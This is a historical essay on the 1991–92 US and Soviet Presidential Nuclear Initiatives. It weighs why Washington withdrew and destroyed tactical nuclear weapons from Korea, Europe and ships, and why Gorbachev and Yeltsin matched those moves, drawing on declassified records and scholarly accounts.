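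The United States gave up less than the speech suggested. The September measures directly eliminated fewer than 3,000 weapons from an American stockpile of about 22,000, the Los Angeles Times reported, and the government had already declared about two-thirds of the eliminated weapons obsolete and due for retirement. So the decision removed fewer than 1,000 weapons that would otherwise have stayed. It retired the rest sooner and, by including everything at once, made it much harder for the Army to keep a few.

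Bush also changed the strategic forces. In September 1991 he took 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, put all American strategic forces under a single command, and cancelled three programmes: a rail-based version of the ten-warhead Peacekeeper missile, the mobile version of a small single-warhead missile, and a new short-range missile for bombers. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 1992 he cancelled the small missile altogether, ended production of the Peacekeeper and of a new warhead for submarine missiles, stopped buying advanced cruise missiles, and limited the B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft. He offered further cuts if Russia gave up all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads. That offer led to the START II treaty, which he and the Russian president signed a year later but which never entered into force.

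### The withdrawal from South Korea

American nuclear weapons had been in South Korea since 1958. *A history of US nuclear weapons in South Korea* (Kristensen and Norris, 2017) puts their peak at about 950 in 1967. Kristensen estimates that about 540 remained in 1976, 150 in 1985 and 100 in 1991. Most of the withdrawal had therefore taken place before the Soviet Union was in danger of collapse.

Scowcroft wanted the rest out too. South Korea had asked for a smaller American nuclear presence as part of its efforts to engage the North, but withdrawing weapons from Korea alone could have looked like a weaker commitment to defending the South. A worldwide withdrawal avoided this problem because the shells in Korea would leave under the same order as those in Germany.

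The plan of 27 September covered the artillery shells in South Korea but not the aircraft bombs. In October, after further consultations with the South Korean government, the administration decided to remove the bombs too. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pull Nuclear Arms From Korea* reported that the decision prepared the way for a renewed demand that North Korea abandon its nuclear programme. The National Security Archive describes the September announcement as the foundation for a major diplomatic initiative towards the North.

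The military treated the Korean withdrawal as urgent and gave it the highest priority for transport, according to the US Pacific Command's official history for 1991, quoted in *Nuclear Brief September 28, 2005*. The first weapons were to leave before American and South Korean defence officials met on 20 November. The artillery shells left before the bombs, and the last weapon left in December.

For years American officials did not specifically confirm that the weapons had left Korea, and rumours persisted in both North and South that some remained. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* describes the Pacific Command's history as the first known American confirmation of the withdrawal and its dates.

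### What the participants wanted

The people who made the decision had different reasons for it. Scowcroft was mainly concerned about allies. German opposition to short-range nuclear weapons had hardened with reunification, because all the weapons would have exploded on German soil. A 155-millimetre howitzer had a maximum range of about 30 kilometres, even with a rocket-assisted shell. During the Cold War, shells fired near the border would have landed in East Germany, which NATO planners regarded as enemy territory, but by 1991 that territory was part of the country NATO was supposed to defend. Scowcroft's other two reasons were the South Korean request and the trouble that naval weapons caused in the ports of anti-nuclear countries.

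Powell's reasons were military. He considered nuclear artillery troublesome to keep, expensive to modernise and obsolete now that conventional weapons were so accurate. In his memoir he wrote of his growing conviction that "tactical nuclear weapons had no place on a battlefield". At the Pentagon briefing he pointed to the Gulf War, in which American forces had used conventional munitions for tasks that planners once thought required tactical nuclear weapons. Koch found that several other senior officers agreed. They expected future wars to resemble the one in Iraq more than a Soviet invasion of Germany.

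American ground-launched weapons were also losing their targets as Soviet troops withdrew eastwards out of range, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The allies were increasingly unwilling to accept replacements. If Washington had kept the shells and missiles, it would have had to let them age in place or argue with the German government over new ones.

Cheney is the best witness to the effect of the coup, because he changed his mind. He told reporters that the coup and its aftermath had changed the administration's thinking, and that even two years earlier he would not have advocated taking nuclear weapons off surface ships or standing down the bombers. He also hoped to use the Soviet Union's political and economic crisis to push Moscow towards drastic cuts, and described military spending as a drag on an economy that could not afford it. The coup was a convenient reason to give for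 a decision he had once resisted, but little else seems to have changed so much for him since the spring.

Bush wanted to make progress while he still had Gorbachev as a partner. His advisers told the Los Angeles Times that he also wanted to be seen leading disarmament rather than following. A senior White House official said more frankly in another Los Angeles Times (1991) report, "This was getting ahead of the curve." The official saw pressure building in Congress and in Europe.

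Money was part of that pressure, though more for missiles and bombers than for artillery shells. Earlier in September the Senate had voted against funding the three strategic programmes that Bush then cancelled. The Pentagon expected to save about $20 billion over their lifetimes, less the penalties it would owe to contractors. Bush warned that some of the steps might cost money at first, and in the speech he asked Congress to fund the B-2 bomber and missile defence in full. Edward Warner, a Soviet specialist at RAND, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, thought Bush wanted to make the best possible case for a defence budget under attack in Congress.

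Worry about Soviet command and control appears in nearly all the accounts. Koch lists it first among the American motives. She writes that leading American officials were seriously concerned during the coup about the reliability of the Soviet command system, and that they remained concerned after Gorbachev's return because the future of the central government was so uncertain. She thinks the prospect of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inheriting the weapons on their territory may have mattered even more. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Records on The President's Nuclear Initiative (PNI)* also gives two reasons for the initiative: concern about the Kremlin's control of its arsenal and recognition that the Eastern bloc had broken up.

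Bush sounded calmer in public. He told Americans on 27 September that he did not believe the coup had put them at greater risk of nuclear attack, adding only that "more can be done" to handle and dismantle Soviet weapons safely. He had good reason to play the danger down, because he was asking Gorbachev for a favour and would not have helped the Soviet leader by telling the world that his country could not look after its weapons.

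### The call for Soviet reciprocity

The fear was that Moscow would lose custody of Soviet warheads. Troops who obeyed Washington held the American shells in Germany and South Korea, and destroying those shells would not by itself secure any depot in Ukraine. It could help only if Moscow did something similar, so the fear most directly influenced the part of the plan that asked the Soviets to reciprocate.

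That part came from the civilians on Cheney's staff. According to Koch, they included it mainly out of concern for the security of Soviet warheads. Short-range warheads worried the Americans most. Officials also told the Los Angeles Times at the time that Bush wanted rapid action on the thousands of artillery shells and battlefield missiles that could become weapons of terror, because he had possible unrest in the republics in mind.

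Bush's requests fit this explanation. He asked the Soviet Union to destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, as the United States would. He also asked it to destroy its nuclear land mines and nuclear anti-aircraft missile warheads, two types of weapon the United States no longer had. The portable mines were among the easiest Soviet weapons to steal.

The American cuts made it easier for Moscow to agree. Soviet generals could hardly have recommended giving up nuclear artillery while the Americans kept theirs. According to the Los Angeles Times, Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association thought that taking American weapons off ships might help the Soviets to withdraw and destroy their own tactical weapons. Washington wanted them to do this, and Mendelsohn thought the Soviets already favoured it. Cheney made a similar point when he challenged the Soviet leaders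 to match their words with deeds.

Bush also proposed talks on the safe storage, transport and destruction of warheads, their physical security, and the command arrangements that protect against unauthorised or accidental use. In October, Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, led a delegation to Moscow and told representatives of Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus that Washington wanted the Soviet arsenal under central control. He warned that a republic that tried to take control itself would lose political access and influence.

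Washington wanted the Soviet warheads in safe hands, but it was cautious about helping with custody. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet negotiators asked at a meeting on 6 October about confidence-building measures and sharing information on how to destroy warheads. The Americans replied that each side's steps were unilateral. A Pentagon paper circulated later that month suggested a small technical team to brief the Soviets on weapons management and physical security, but it limited any exchange to non-sensitive information about safe storage and transport.

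The United States was also ready to go ahead if Moscow did nothing. Only the proposed talks and the treaty on multiple-warhead missiles depended on a Soviet response, and the officials Koch interviewed had not expected such a quick or full one. Cheney warned that the relaxation of alert would not last unless the Soviets made similar moves. Washington could reverse many of the September measures within 24 hours, but the Army could not recover a dismantled shell. Destroying the ground-launched weapons gave Washington little leverage over Moscow, and it made sense only if American leaders no longer had a use for them.

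### Carrying out the orders

On the morning after the speech, Cheney signed the orders to take the bombers and the Minuteman II missiles off alert, and Powell expected this to be done by the end of the day. A separate memorandum with the same date assigned Powell to prepare the orders for withdrawing the tactical weapons, and made the under secretary of defence for acquisition responsible for having the ground-launched ones destroyed. The Joint Chiefs then told commanders by telegram that all ground-launched nuclear weapons were to be destroyed, and reminded them that nuclear deterrence remained a "cornerstone" of defence policy.

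The withdrawals took about nine months. The weapons in South Korea were gone by the end of 1991 and those in Europe by the middle of 1992. In *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, Bush (1992) announced on 2 July that all the planned withdrawals were complete and that every ground-launched tactical weapon was back on American territory. He said the weapons designated for destruction were "being retired and scheduled" for it, but did not say that they had been destroyed.

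Destroying the warheads took much longer than withdrawing them. The United States dismantles nuclear warheads only at the Pantex plant in Texas, and because the plant's capacity was limited, some types took much of the 1990s. The W79 artillery shell was among the first weapons to leave South Korea, but Pantex did not dismantle the last one until 2003. Some of the shells Bush had promised to destroy therefore remained in storage on American soil for more than a decade after his speech.

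The total stockpile still fell quickly, from 21,392 active and inactive warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994, a drop of 49 per cent, according to Koch. She says that no other period in American nuclear history saw so large a reduction in so short a time, and she considers the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives largely responsible for the most sweeping nuclear reductions in history.

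The pledges seem to have played a smaller role, at least on the American side. The 2,100 ground-launched weapons were only about a fifth of the 10,413 warheads that left the stockpile in those four years. Even all the weapons that Bush's first announcement directly eliminated, nearly 3,000, were less than a third. The remaining cuts presumably came from retirements already under way, preparations for START I and a later reduction in aircraft bombs. The American arsenal was going to shrink considerably in the early 1990s regardless of what happened in Moscow.

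## Nuclear weapons taken off ships and submarines

In September 1991, Washington was worried about Soviet warheads. American sailors guarded the US Navy's own tactical nuclear weapons, and nobody expected them to stop obeying Washington. Bush took those weapons off the ships anyway, mostly because they had become a nuisance and conventional weapons could do the same job. Moving them ashore ended the nuisance, so the United States could clear its ships of them and still keep some.

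### What the navies carried

The US Navy had been cutting its tactical nuclear weapons for some years. In 1987 it had more than 3,700 of them for almost 240 ships and attack submarines, according to Kristensen's *US Navy Instruction Confirms Retirement of Nuclear Tomahawk Cruise Missile*. Many were for use at sea against submarines and aircraft. By the end of 1990 the Navy had retired three types of these weapons without any agreement with Moscow, and the government had cancelled their replacements. Outsiders learned of the plan only because researchers used the Freedom of Information Act.

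The remaining weapons were bombs and the nuclear Tomahawk, a land-attack cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* dates the Tomahawk's deployment to the mid-1980s and gives its range as 2,500 kilometres. That range is long for a tactical weapon, but US-Soviet arms control limits did not cover the missile, and Bush grouped it with the tactical weapons.

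About 500 tactical nuclear weapons were at sea in September 1991. According to Polmar (1991), in *Getting Rid of the Nukes*, about 400 were bombs and depth bombs on aircraft carriers, and the other 100 or so were Tomahawks on cruisers, destroyers and attack submarines. The Navy had another 250 Tomahawks at bases in the United States.

| American weapon | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
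| SUBROC | Rocket fired by one submarine at another | Retired in 1989 |
| ASROC | Rocket carrying a depth bomb, fired from a ship | Retired in 1990 |
| Terrier | Anti-aircraft missile | Retired in 1990 |
| B57 | Depth bomb dropped from aircraft | Ashore by mid-1992, then destroyed |
| B61 | Bomb for carrier aircraft | Ashore by mid-1992, then stored |
| Nuclear Tomahawk | Cruise missile for targets on land | Ashore by mid-1992, stored, then retired after 2010 |

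The Soviet navy still had a full range of weapons for fighting other ships, including nuclear torpedoes and anti-ship missiles.

### The trouble of having them aboard

The US Navy refused to confirm or deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. A country that banned these weapons therefore could not tell which ships had them, and had to either turn them all away or avoid asking.

In 1984 New Zealand's government banned visits by nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships, and the Reagan administration ended defence cooperation with the country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassified*. Washington did this partly to warn its European allies, but the warning did not work. In 1988 the Danish parliament voted to make the government tell visiting warships about Denmark's ban on nuclear weapons, and the government called an election over the vote. In 1990 Sweden's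 governing party decided to begin enforcing the Swedish ban. Japanese governments avoided a confrontation by secretly accepting nuclear weapons in their ports, although Japanese law prohibited them.

Disarming a few ships would not have ended these disputes, because the Navy would still have refused to say which ones it had disarmed. New Zealand was not fully satisfied even when all of them were disarmed, because its ban also covered nuclear propulsion. JPRS (1991) lists a news agency report of 14 October 1991 that the cabinet would review that part of the ban, but defence relations did not recover until the Obama administration.

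Captains had also long complained about the time, money and manpower that went into guarding nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why the Pentagon Isn't Blasting Defense Cuts*. The weapons took up storage space, and their safety and security procedures kept sailors from other training. Unlike a conventional Tomahawk, a nuclear one needed a reliability programme for the people around it and a special message system for ordering its launch. A senior Pentagon official looked forward to getting rid of the "hassle" and expected significant savings.

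Keeping nuclear weapons at sea also risked accidents. In November 1975 the cruiser *Belknap* collided with the carrier *John F. Kennedy* east of Sicily and burned for two and a half hours. The fire stopped a few metres from the magazine that held the cruiser's nuclear warheads. Ten years earlier, an aircraft carrying a nuclear bomb had rolled off the carrier *Ticonderoga* near Japan's Ryukyu Islands and sunk with its pilot in nearly 5,000 metres of water. The Navy never recovered the bomb, so it had technically lost custody, though anyone else was unlikely to retrieve it from that depth.

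The Navy might have put up with all this for weapons it expected to use. But the Gulf War had weakened the case for nuclear weapons at sea, as it had on land, according to Stars and Stripes (1992). The Los Angeles Times reported that nobody had seriously considered using nuclear weapons in that war, and that military planners had let it be known that there were none in the theatre. The Federation of American Scientists, however, found that the carrier *America* had sailed to the war with nuclear strike and depth bombs on board, so the planners may not have been counting ships. The *America*'s crew had guarded these bombs throughout a war in which their commanders had no plans to use them.

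### The worry about terrorists

The one American worry about custody on record was that missiles on the open decks of surface ships were exposed to terrorists. That cannot explain the whole withdrawal, because Bush also removed the Tomahawks from submarines, where no intruder could have walked up to them, and the bombs from the carriers.

American officials considered submarines safe in this respect. In Moscow on 6 October, the American negotiator Reginald Bartholomew said that a submarine 300 metres down was much less vulnerable to terrorists than a mobile missile on land, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991). The Navy had 5,716 nuclear weapons at sea in 1990. The great majority were warheads on ballistic missile submarines, and these stayed where they were. The government removed only the least useful tenth of its weapons at sea,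 which it would hardly have done if it had feared for them in general.

Some people in Washington did cite the danger of misuse. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said on the night of the speech that the United States was now stronger in conventional forces and was worried about terrorist, unauthorised or accidental use. "So, the fewer nuclear weapons there are, the better off we are," he told the Los Angeles Times. But Aspin had no part in the decision, and he was arguing for fewer weapons, whereas moving weapons ashore does not reduce their number.

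### Stored or destroyed

The Joint Chiefs of Staff first proposed eliminating all naval tactical nuclear weapons, but civilians in Cheney's office insisted on keeping a large share of the Tomahawk warheads in storage, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

The Los Angeles Times reported that some Defence Department civilians objected to taking the Tomahawk off submarines. They argued that a missile that could come from anywhere and was almost impossible to intercept would "concentrate" the minds of potential aggressors in the Third World. Cheney and Powell could not think of a threat there that would require the immediate use of nuclear weapons, so they overruled the civilians on deployment, though the missile itself was kept.

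According to the Los Angeles Times, Cheney and Powell told reporters that the Navy would destroy half of the weapons coming ashore, including all the depth bombs, and store the other half for emergencies. If they meant half of the 500 weapons at sea, the Navy stored about 150 bombs along with the 100 Tomahawks. It kept all its Tomahawks, which were its most capable tactical weapon, including the 250 already ashore.

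The compromise was possible because nearly everything the Navy disliked about these weapons came from having them on ships. Storing the warheads in bunkers in the United States avoided objections in ports and distractions for crews. Destroying them would also have saved the cost of guarding them, but it would have removed the option of using them later. That option was worth little for the artillery shells, which neither Powell nor the German government wanted back.

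The lack of verification also suited the Navy. It had always resisted limits on cruise missiles because inspectors would have had to search its ships and submarines to count the missiles. A senior Navy official said there was no resistance to a unilateral withdrawal as long as no inspections came with it.

Bush had promised only that ships would not carry tactical nuclear weapons in "normal circumstances". The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* explains that this implicitly left the United States free to put them back in a crisis. Pentagon officials thought that stored weapons could return to the fleet quickly, perhaps within days. Other defence officials told the Los Angeles Times that bringing the fleet home and arming it might take as long as three weeks.

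Polmar, a naval analyst, doubted that the Navy would remain able to put nuclear weapons back on its ships as its budget and workforce shrank. Stored bombs last for years, but a carrier also needs people who know how to handle them. He was soon proved right about surface ships. Ships stopped loading the weapons after Bush's speech, those already abroad unloaded theirs as they came home, and the last weapons were ashore by the time of Bush's July 1992 statement. The nuclear weapons crew of the *John F. Kennedy* disbanded in February 1993. In 1994 the Clinton administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, ended the ability of all surface ships to launch nuclear weapons.

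### The Soviet pledge and the American refusal

On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev matched the American naval withdrawal by promising to remove all tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines. These weapons, along with those of land-based naval aircraft, would go into central storage, and some would be destroyed. The Director of Central Intelligence estimated that 1,300 to 2,800 warheads would go into storage. The Soviet navy would still be able to arm its ships and aircraft with nuclear weapons, but doing so would take longer.

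Fear of secession probably mattered less for naval warheads than for the army's, because 198 of the 224 nuclear-capable submarines and 120 of the 158 surface ships were based in Russia, by the same agency's count. But the Soviet navy did have a control problem, since crews at sea held their own warheads. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, men on Soviet submarines readied nuclear weapons for use while American ships hunted them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Whatever Gorbachev's reasons, moving the warheads ashore took the decision to ready them for use away from the crews.

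Gorbachev also offered to go further than Bush by destroying all naval tactical weapons if the United States did the same. Aleksei Obukhov, a deputy foreign minister, raised the offer with Bartholomew in Moscow the next day. Bartholomew replied that the United States considered naval weapons in light of the whole world situation, not only the balance with the Soviet Union, and that keeping some would serve international stability. This reply comes from the Soviet record of the meeting, but it fits the case Pentagon civilians had made for keeping the Tomahawk.

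Washington was thus turning down the destruction of more than a thousand Soviet warheads in exchange for about 350 Tomahawks and some bombs that its own Joint Chiefs had been willing to scrap. If fear of stray Soviet warheads had outweighed everything else, the exchange should have been attractive. Washington did have reasons to hesitate. The Soviet warheads were going into storage anyway and would have taken years to dismantle, and a mutual ban would have reopened the question of inspections. *Naval arms control*, an article from the Henry L. Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, described the Navy as the service most averse to arms control and predicted that formal naval agreements would remain out of reach.

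Russia later kept most of its naval weapons too. In January 1992 Yeltsin promised to eliminate a third of them, and in 2007 the head of the 12th Main Directorate, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said those on nuclear submarines had been cut by 30 per cent. Kristensen thinks Russia has kept the rest because American conventional naval forces are stronger than its own. That same American advantage had made the US Navy's nuclear weapons dispensable, so neither navy's choice had much to do with custody.

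The two governments also understood storage differently. According to Sokov and Potter, the Americans took "central storage" to mean sites far from the ships, but the Russian depots could be at naval bases. Yet the United States also planned in 1991 to lock its Navy's weapons in bunkers at naval bases. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia could put tactical weapons back on its ships and submarines if necessary, and that "no one should doubt that".

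### The end of the nuclear Tomahawk

After 1994 the nuclear Tomahawk was the US Navy's only tactical nuclear weapon. Some attack submarines kept the equipment to fire it, but the missiles never went back to sea.

Kristensen reports that the Navy wanted to retire the missile early in George W. Bush's presidency, but officials in the National Security Council and the defence secretary's office insisted that the United States needed it for certain missions to defend its allies. Civilians were again protecting a nuclear weapon that the armed forces wanted to give up. The missile survived the Nuclear Posture Review of 2001, and submarines continued to test-launch it until 2005. The ability to use it from submarines therefore lasted much longer than Polmar had expected. Kristensen says that keeping the missile cost tens of millions of dollars and took up countless hours of sailors' time.

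By 2009 the argument over retiring the nuclear Tomahawk missile (TLAM-N) was largely about Japan. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Why The Navy Should Retire TLAM-N* (2009) urged Japanese officials to let the United States retire the missile and warned that Tomahawks sometimes go astray.

The Obama administration decided to retire the nuclear-armed Tomahawk missile in its Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010. The review, quoted by Inside Defense, said that the missile served "a redundant purpose" because bombers and fighters could carry nuclear weapons to a region in a crisis, and long-range missiles could hit any potential adversary from where they were. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the Tomahawk had "really been on the sidelines" for several years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

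About 260 of the missiles were left by then. The Pantex plant had dismantled all their warheads by the end of the 2012 financial year, and in February 2013 the Navy issued new nuclear weapons instructions that no longer mentioned the missile. Until Pantex dismantled the warheads, a president could have ordered the missiles back onto submarines. The nuclear missile that the United States now plans for its submarines has to be new.

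## Gorbachev's reply and the Soviet army's warheads

Gorbachev replied on 5 October 1991, eight days after Bush's speech. He promised to destroy all the nuclear warheads for the Soviet army's artillery, short-range missiles and land mines. Many of these warheads were in republics that might soon become foreign countries, whereas Soviet warships could unload most of theirs in Russian ports. Fear of losing custody is therefore more likely to have shaped this promise than the other Soviet ones.

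### Eight days

Gorbachev had received Bush's letter and asked his defence and foreign ministries for a preliminary analysis before the two men spoke by telephone on 27 September. According to the White House's *Telcon with Mikhail Gorbachev, President of the USSR* (1991), the American record of the call, he told Bush that much still needed clarifying, so he could give a positive answer only "in principle". He offered to announce it on that evening's television news, but Bush explained that his own speech would not begin until 3 a.m. Moscow time.

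Gorbachev asked about nuclear testing, the other nuclear powers and which naval weapons the plan covered. Bush mentioned the safety, security and command of nuclear weapons. Neither man brought up the warheads in the republics.

A small team from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries worked out the reply, according to Sokov and Potter, the former of whom worked in the foreign ministry at the time. It probably helped that Yazov, the defence minister who had joined the coup, was no longer in office. Even so, American intelligence analysts doubted that the Soviet government had had time to think through its positions, and they reported that parts of the military still resisted arms control.

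### The promises of October and January

Gorbachev promised to destroy all of the army's nuclear warheads, but he offered to store most other kinds and destroy only some. In January 1992 Yeltsin repeated the promises on behalf of Russia and gave fractions for the vaguer ones. The table lists both pledges alongside the American estimates of November 1991.

| Warheads for | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 | American estimate |
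|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all | 2,500–6,000 |
| Artillery | Destroy all | Destroy all | 1,500–3,000 |
| Nuclear land mines | Destroy all | Destroy all | 50–200 |
| Land-based anti-aircraft missiles | Withdraw, destroy some | Destroy half | Not included |
| Ships and submarines | Central storage, destroy some | Destroy a third | 1,000–2,000 |
| Naval aircraft | Central storage, destroy some | Destroy a third, or half if they count as air-launched | 300–800 |
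| Tactical aircraft | Central storage, if the United States did the same | Destroy half | 2,000–3,500 |

Gorbachev also promised to take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert and cut strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that START I allowed. Much of this was less generous than it sounded. The National Intelligence Council's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991) points out that most of the missiles were old and some were already out of service. The Soviet Union did not normally keep its bombers on alert anyway. Giving up all the army's nuclear warheads was a bigger change, because Moscow had until then been unwilling to do it.

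On 29 October, Gorbachev handed Bush a paper that set deadlines for destroying the warheads: 1995 for naval weapons, 1996 for anti-aircraft missiles, 1998 for nuclear mines, and 2000 for artillery shells and tactical missiles. Chernyaev, who advised Gorbachev on foreign policy, reproduces the paper in *Excerpt from the Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary* (1991).

Fear of theft does not explain this order. Portable mines and artillery shells were among the easiest weapons to steal, yet they came last. The navy's weapons came first, even though most of its ships and submarines were in Russia. The army's warheads may have come last because there were so many of them. In the meantime, their security would depend on moving them somewhere safer.

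### How much of the arsenal the pledges covered

The Director of Central Intelligence estimated that Gorbachev's unilateral steps would destroy between 4,000 and 9,000 warheads. This range comes from adding up the table's three army categories: missiles, artillery and mines. The low estimates total 4,050 and the high ones 9,200. Missile warheads make up most of the total and most of the uncertainty.

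The naval categories add another 1,300 to 2,800 warheads for central storage. This brings the total to be destroyed or centrally stored to 5,350 of 7,350 warheads (73 per cent) using the low estimates, or 12,000 of 15,500 (77 per cent) using the high ones. Both percentages are close to the analysts' figure of "almost 75 percent". The rest were weapons for tactical aircraft.

Including the anti-aircraft warheads changes the share only slightly. It is 73 per cent on Norris and Arkin's estimates and 68 per cent on those of Arbatov, who thought there were many more aircraft weapons.

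Sokov and Potter report that in 2007 Verkhovtsev, the head of the 12th Main Directorate, said the Gorbachev and Yeltsin pledges together called for a 64 per cent reduction. Applying Yeltsin's fractions to Arbatov's estimates gives 63 per cent, if warheads for naval aircraft count as air-launched. Norris and Arkin's estimates give 64 per cent, though their total is almost 7,000 warheads smaller. Moscow would have had to destroy about 13,700 warheads if Arbatov was right, but only about 9,500 if Norris and Arkin were. Since neither president gave a starting number, foreign governments could not tell from the percentage how many warheads Russia had promised to destroy.

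### The American explanation

The American analysts thought that Gorbachev probably acted less for military reasons than because he needed to give Bush a generous answer and deal with growing concern about tactical warheads in the republics. Nuclear security had become a top priority for the Soviet leadership before Bush's speech. The analysts were almost certain that, even if Bush had offered nothing, Moscow would have used the prospect of talks with Washington as another argument for keeping nuclear weapons under central control.

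Bush's offer also helped Moscow politically. The Soviet government could tell the republics that the United States wanted to deal with one nuclear authority, and Gorbachev could again present himself as a reliable negotiating partner. But the analysts questioned whether he could fully carry out his own proposals.

The analysts were less certain why Gorbachev promised to destroy all the army's warheads and not only some. They wrote that Moscow "may have hoped" to appeal to the republics. The leaders of Ukraine and Kazakhstan had made clear that they resented the idea of Russia acquiring every Soviet warhead. They may have found destruction easier to accept, since Russia would not end up with the shells and missile warheads either.

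The weapons were also much less useful now that Moscow no longer planned for an offensive into Western Europe. Soviet military writers had argued since the mid-1980s that new conventional weapons could do the same damage to an enemy's forces with less risk of escalation. The analysts concluded that the senior leadership probably thought the army could do without nuclear warheads.

All of this was inference by people outside the Soviet government. The Chinese weekly *Liaowang* drew similar conclusions in October, writing that there was "no way to control strictly such weapons" and that Moscow shared Washington's worry about them falling into the hands of local leaders, according to a translation in JPRS. It also cited the cost of the arsenal and Gorbachev's reduced prestige after the coup.

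The locations of the depots support the American explanation. The Director of Central Intelligence counted 54 depots that served the ground forces, only 23 of them in Russia. Of the 64 depots that served air and naval units, 40 were in Russia. The warheads that Gorbachev promised to destroy completely were therefore the ones whose depots were most likely to be outside Russia.

The aircraft weapons fit the explanation less well. Only 44 per cent of the nuclear-capable aircraft in active air force and air defence units were based in Russia. Ukraine had about 900 and Byelorussia about 500. A government worried mainly about custody would have wanted the aircraft's bombs out of the other republics too, but Gorbachev offered to put them in central storage only if the United States did the same with its own.

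The condition suggests that Soviet leaders were still bargaining. They had long wanted cuts in NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft. The Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, indicated to the Americans that even the officials most willing to make unilateral cuts saw Western air power as a threat. But the condition does not prove that Moscow was content to leave bombs in the republics, since it had brought warheads back from the Caucasus without announcing it and could do so again.

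### What Soviet officials said

American and Soviet officials met in Moscow on 6 October, the day after Gorbachev's speech. Deputy Foreign Minister Obukhov led the Soviet side. For the first time, the Soviet government needed the republics present at nuclear talks with the United States. The participants listed in the National Security Archive's translation of the Soviet record include a Russian deputy foreign minister and officials from the Ukrainian and Belarusian foreign ministries and Kazakhstan's mission in Moscow.

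The talks clarified the promise about missiles. Bartholomew asked whether the Soviet Union would have no nuclear warheads left for surface-to-surface missiles of less than intercontinental range. Obukhov said yes. The INF Treaty of 1987 had already eliminated the medium-range missiles, and the Soviet Union would now destroy the warheads for the tactical ones. Bartholomew confirmed that the United States would have none either, and no nuclear artillery. He promised to provide regular information on the schedule and procedures for destroying the American weapons and said he assumed the Soviet side would do the same.

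Obukhov then pressed for the storage of aircraft weapons. He argued that since both sides were withdrawing their land and naval weapons, it was logical to withdraw air force weapons as well. Bartholomew said that he was personally intrigued by the idea, but that the Pentagon would receive it "without much joy". American planners had considered aircraft weapons while preparing Bush's initiative but had seen no way to reduce them, given their role in Europe.

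In the published excerpts from that day, Obukhov spoke about stability and the balance of forces and did not cite a danger of losing warheads. According to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of the Consultations* (1991), the Americans asked directly about unauthorised use of strategic weapons the next day. Obukhov replied that the Soviet control system guaranteed against it. Sergei Rogov, an academic on the Soviet team, asked in turn whether the United States meant to put permissive action links on its submarine missiles.

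Obukhov's silence is only weak evidence that Moscow was unconcerned. He was speaking to a former enemy, with officials from four republics in the room, and admitting that Moscow might lose control of the weapons would have weakened its case for keeping control. The Ukrainian official, Vladimir Belashov, told the meeting that any decision about the weapons in Ukraine had to take account of the Ukrainian people's opinion.

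On 8 October Bartholomew discussed the republics with Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser to Gorbachev. According to Yakovlev's account in the National Security Archive's *Main Content of the Conversation* (1991), Bartholomew said that Washington opposed any republic becoming a nuclear state, but considered the republics' say over weapons on their territory a matter for them to settle with Moscow. By the end of the month Gorbachev had agreed to give them some say. The paper he handed to Bush announced a committee to oversee the cuts, with members from Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

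A senior official of the Russian republic told the *Independent* on 14 October that, contrary to what Gorbachev had said, Soviet nuclear weapons outside Russia were not under firm central control. JPRS carries a Chinese news agency's summary of the newspaper's report. The statement is useful because it comes from inside the country, but the Russian government was competing with Gorbachev for power and had an interest in bringing the weapons to Russia.

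Sokov gives the most direct Soviet testimony about motive. He and Potter write that control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus was a "paramount concern" in Moscow. Sokov worked in the relevant ministry at the time, but he was writing 27 years later. The mention of the Caucasus is puzzling because, according to three Russian generals, the last warheads had left the region by the summer of 1990. Sokov and Potter also treat the attempt to seize nuclear weapons in Azerbaijan as established, though the evidence for it is poor. Their account is good evidence that Soviet officials were worried, but it is less reliable on which warheads worried them in October 1991.

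### Money

Sokov and Potter think savings from disarmament mattered even more to Moscow than to Washington. A Soviet estimate of 19 October can be used to test this for the tactical weapons. The National Security Archive's *Reference on expected reductions of defense allocations* (1991) estimates that Gorbachev's whole package would save 12,150 million roubles and cost 1,117 million to carry out, a net saving of about 11 billion.

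Ending development and production of the tactical warheads and spending less on maintenance would apparently save 1,758 million roubles. But destroying the warheads would cost 960 million, 86 per cent of the cost of the whole package. The net saving would be about 800 million, only 7 per cent of the total. Cutting the armed forces by 700,000 men would apparently save 4,700 million.

Gorbachev could have kept most of the savings without promising to destroy any tactical warheads. Officials also submitted these figures two weeks after his speech, so he cannot have based his decision on them, though he surely knew the country was short of money. The need to save explains the troop cuts much better than it explains the destruction of artillery shells.

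### Gorbachev's older proposals

Gorbachev had wanted to abolish tactical nuclear weapons since well before the Soviet Union began to break up. In January 1986 he proposed eliminating all the world's nuclear weapons by the year 2000, with tactical weapons to be eliminated during the 1990s. In the INF Treaty he gave up the Oka, a modern short-range missile that his generals wanted to keep. The National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. Nuclear Pullback in 1991 Matched by Rapid Soviet Cuts* (2016) describes Bush's initiatives as taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

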